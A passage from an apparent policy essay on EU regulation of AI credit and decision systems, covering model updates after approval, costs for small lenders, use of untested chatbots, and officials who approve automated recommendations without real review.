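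The model in that example is a decision tree, which is fairly easy to analyse. A bank with an erratic model might have to admit that its advice holds only if almost nothing in the customer's life changes. That admission would be useful to the customer, and the embarrassment would give the bank a reason to choose a steadier model. But the customer still has to trust the card unless a regulator checks it.

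### Updates after approval

Approval applies to the version of a system that someone examined, and companies change their systems often. If a bank retrains its credit model every month and a review takes three months, the bank will have replaced the model by the time the reviewers report on it.

A regulator could approve small changes in advance. The bank might be allowed to retrain its model on new data as long as it tested each version on the same several thousand files and no more than, say, 1% of the decisions changed. A larger change would require a new review. Many small changes could still add up to a large one, so the regulator should compare each version with the last one it reviewed rather than with the version just before it. France already requires public authorities to keep control of changes to systems that revise their own rules while in use, if the algorithm decides alone.

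Customers also need protection when a bank updates its model. If a bank advises someone to pay off a debt and then changes its model, she may follow the advice and be refused again. The law could require the bank to honour its advice for a year if the rest of her file has not become worse. It could also require the bank to keep each old version of the model for as long as customers may appeal, because nobody can rerun a disputed decision without it.

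The EU AI Act's exemption for older systems can discourage improvement. A bank whose old model is exempt may put off a redesign that would make it safer, because the redesign would bring the model under the Act. Public authorities have a final deadline for bringing their older systems into compliance, and a similar deadline for private companies would remove the incentive to delay redesigns.

### The cost to small deployers

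A test with several hundred participants, planted mistakes and an independent organiser might cost €50,000. That is five cents per application for a bank that decides a million applications a year, but €25 for a credit union that decides 2,000. A strict rule could prevent small lenders from using AI that their larger competitors can afford, and could leave customers with fewer lenders to choose from.

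Suppliers could bear much of this cost instead. If 100 credit unions buy the same system, the supplier can pay for one test and divide the cost among them, at €500 each. Each credit union would still need to check that the system works on its own customers and that its staff use it as the supplier intended. A small lender could also use a published points score, which costs little to explain and may be about as accurate on ordinary loan data.

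Smaller firms may need help more than exemptions. Sovrano and colleagues say that these firms find it especially hard to work out which explanation methods would satisfy the AI Act. The Research Institute - Digital Human Rights Center's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), a guide commissioned by Austria's social affairs ministry, covers how businesses can answer a request under Article 86. The EU's 2026 amendments also lower the maximum fines for companies somewhat above the usual size limit for small businesses. Lower fines reduce what these companies can lose from a mistake, but do not help a customer who received a false explanation.

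### Use that moves to general chatbots

If a bank is barred from using an opaque credit model, its loan officers may turn to a general chatbot instead. That would leave applicants worse off, because nobody has tested the chatbot for lending.

A law can reduce this risk by regulating the decision instead of the software. In the United States, for example, a lender must state its principal reasons for refusing credit, whether or not it consulted a chatbot. Article 86 of the AI Act is weaker here because its right to an explanation depends on the use of a high-risk system, which the applicant would first have to discover. Banks could also block outside chatbots on work computers and keep records of the ones they allow, though an officer could still use a blocked chatbot on a phone.

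The EU has strengthened supervision of the companies that make these chatbots. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, alone supervises many systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. It can order access to a system, demand explanations of it and appoint independent experts to help. To enforce such orders, it can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover. But systems that financial institutions provide and systems for the courts can fall outside this arrangement. The AI Office can also examine a chatbot more easily than it can find out what an individual loan officer typed into it.

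None of this helps when people consult a chatbot themselves. If a hospital is barred from offering a well-tested opaque system for checking symptoms, some patients will ask a chatbot that nobody has tested for the purpose. Legislators should count the harm to these patients against the rule. The harm will be small if the hospital can offer another quick, free option, and larger if the alternative is a three-week wait for an appointment.

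### Officials who sign without reading

Many rules apply only when a computer decides alone, so an organisation can try to avoid them by having an employee approve each result. An official who approves 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day spends less than two and a half minutes on each, and may not have time to open the file.

The law has begun to close this gap. In 2023 the CJEU held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Article 86 of the EU AI Act goes further by covering decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, even if a person makes them. Having an official sign the decision therefore does not remove the duty to explain it. Nor does it improve the explanation if the official has not read the file, because he can only repeat the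 system's output.

A regulator can test whether officials are paying attention. Airports test baggage screeners by adding images of fake weapons to real X-rays, and a regulator could add invented files with wrong recommendations to an official's normal work. Suppose officials who see no recommendation decide 35 of 50 such files correctly. If an official who sees the wrong recommendations corrects only five of the 50, his review adds very little, and the regulator could treat the decisions as automated.

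Officials could also record their own decision before they see the system's. This would prevent them from copying it, though they might still change their minds too easily. It would mean paying someone to read every file, an expense many organisations buy these systems to avoid.
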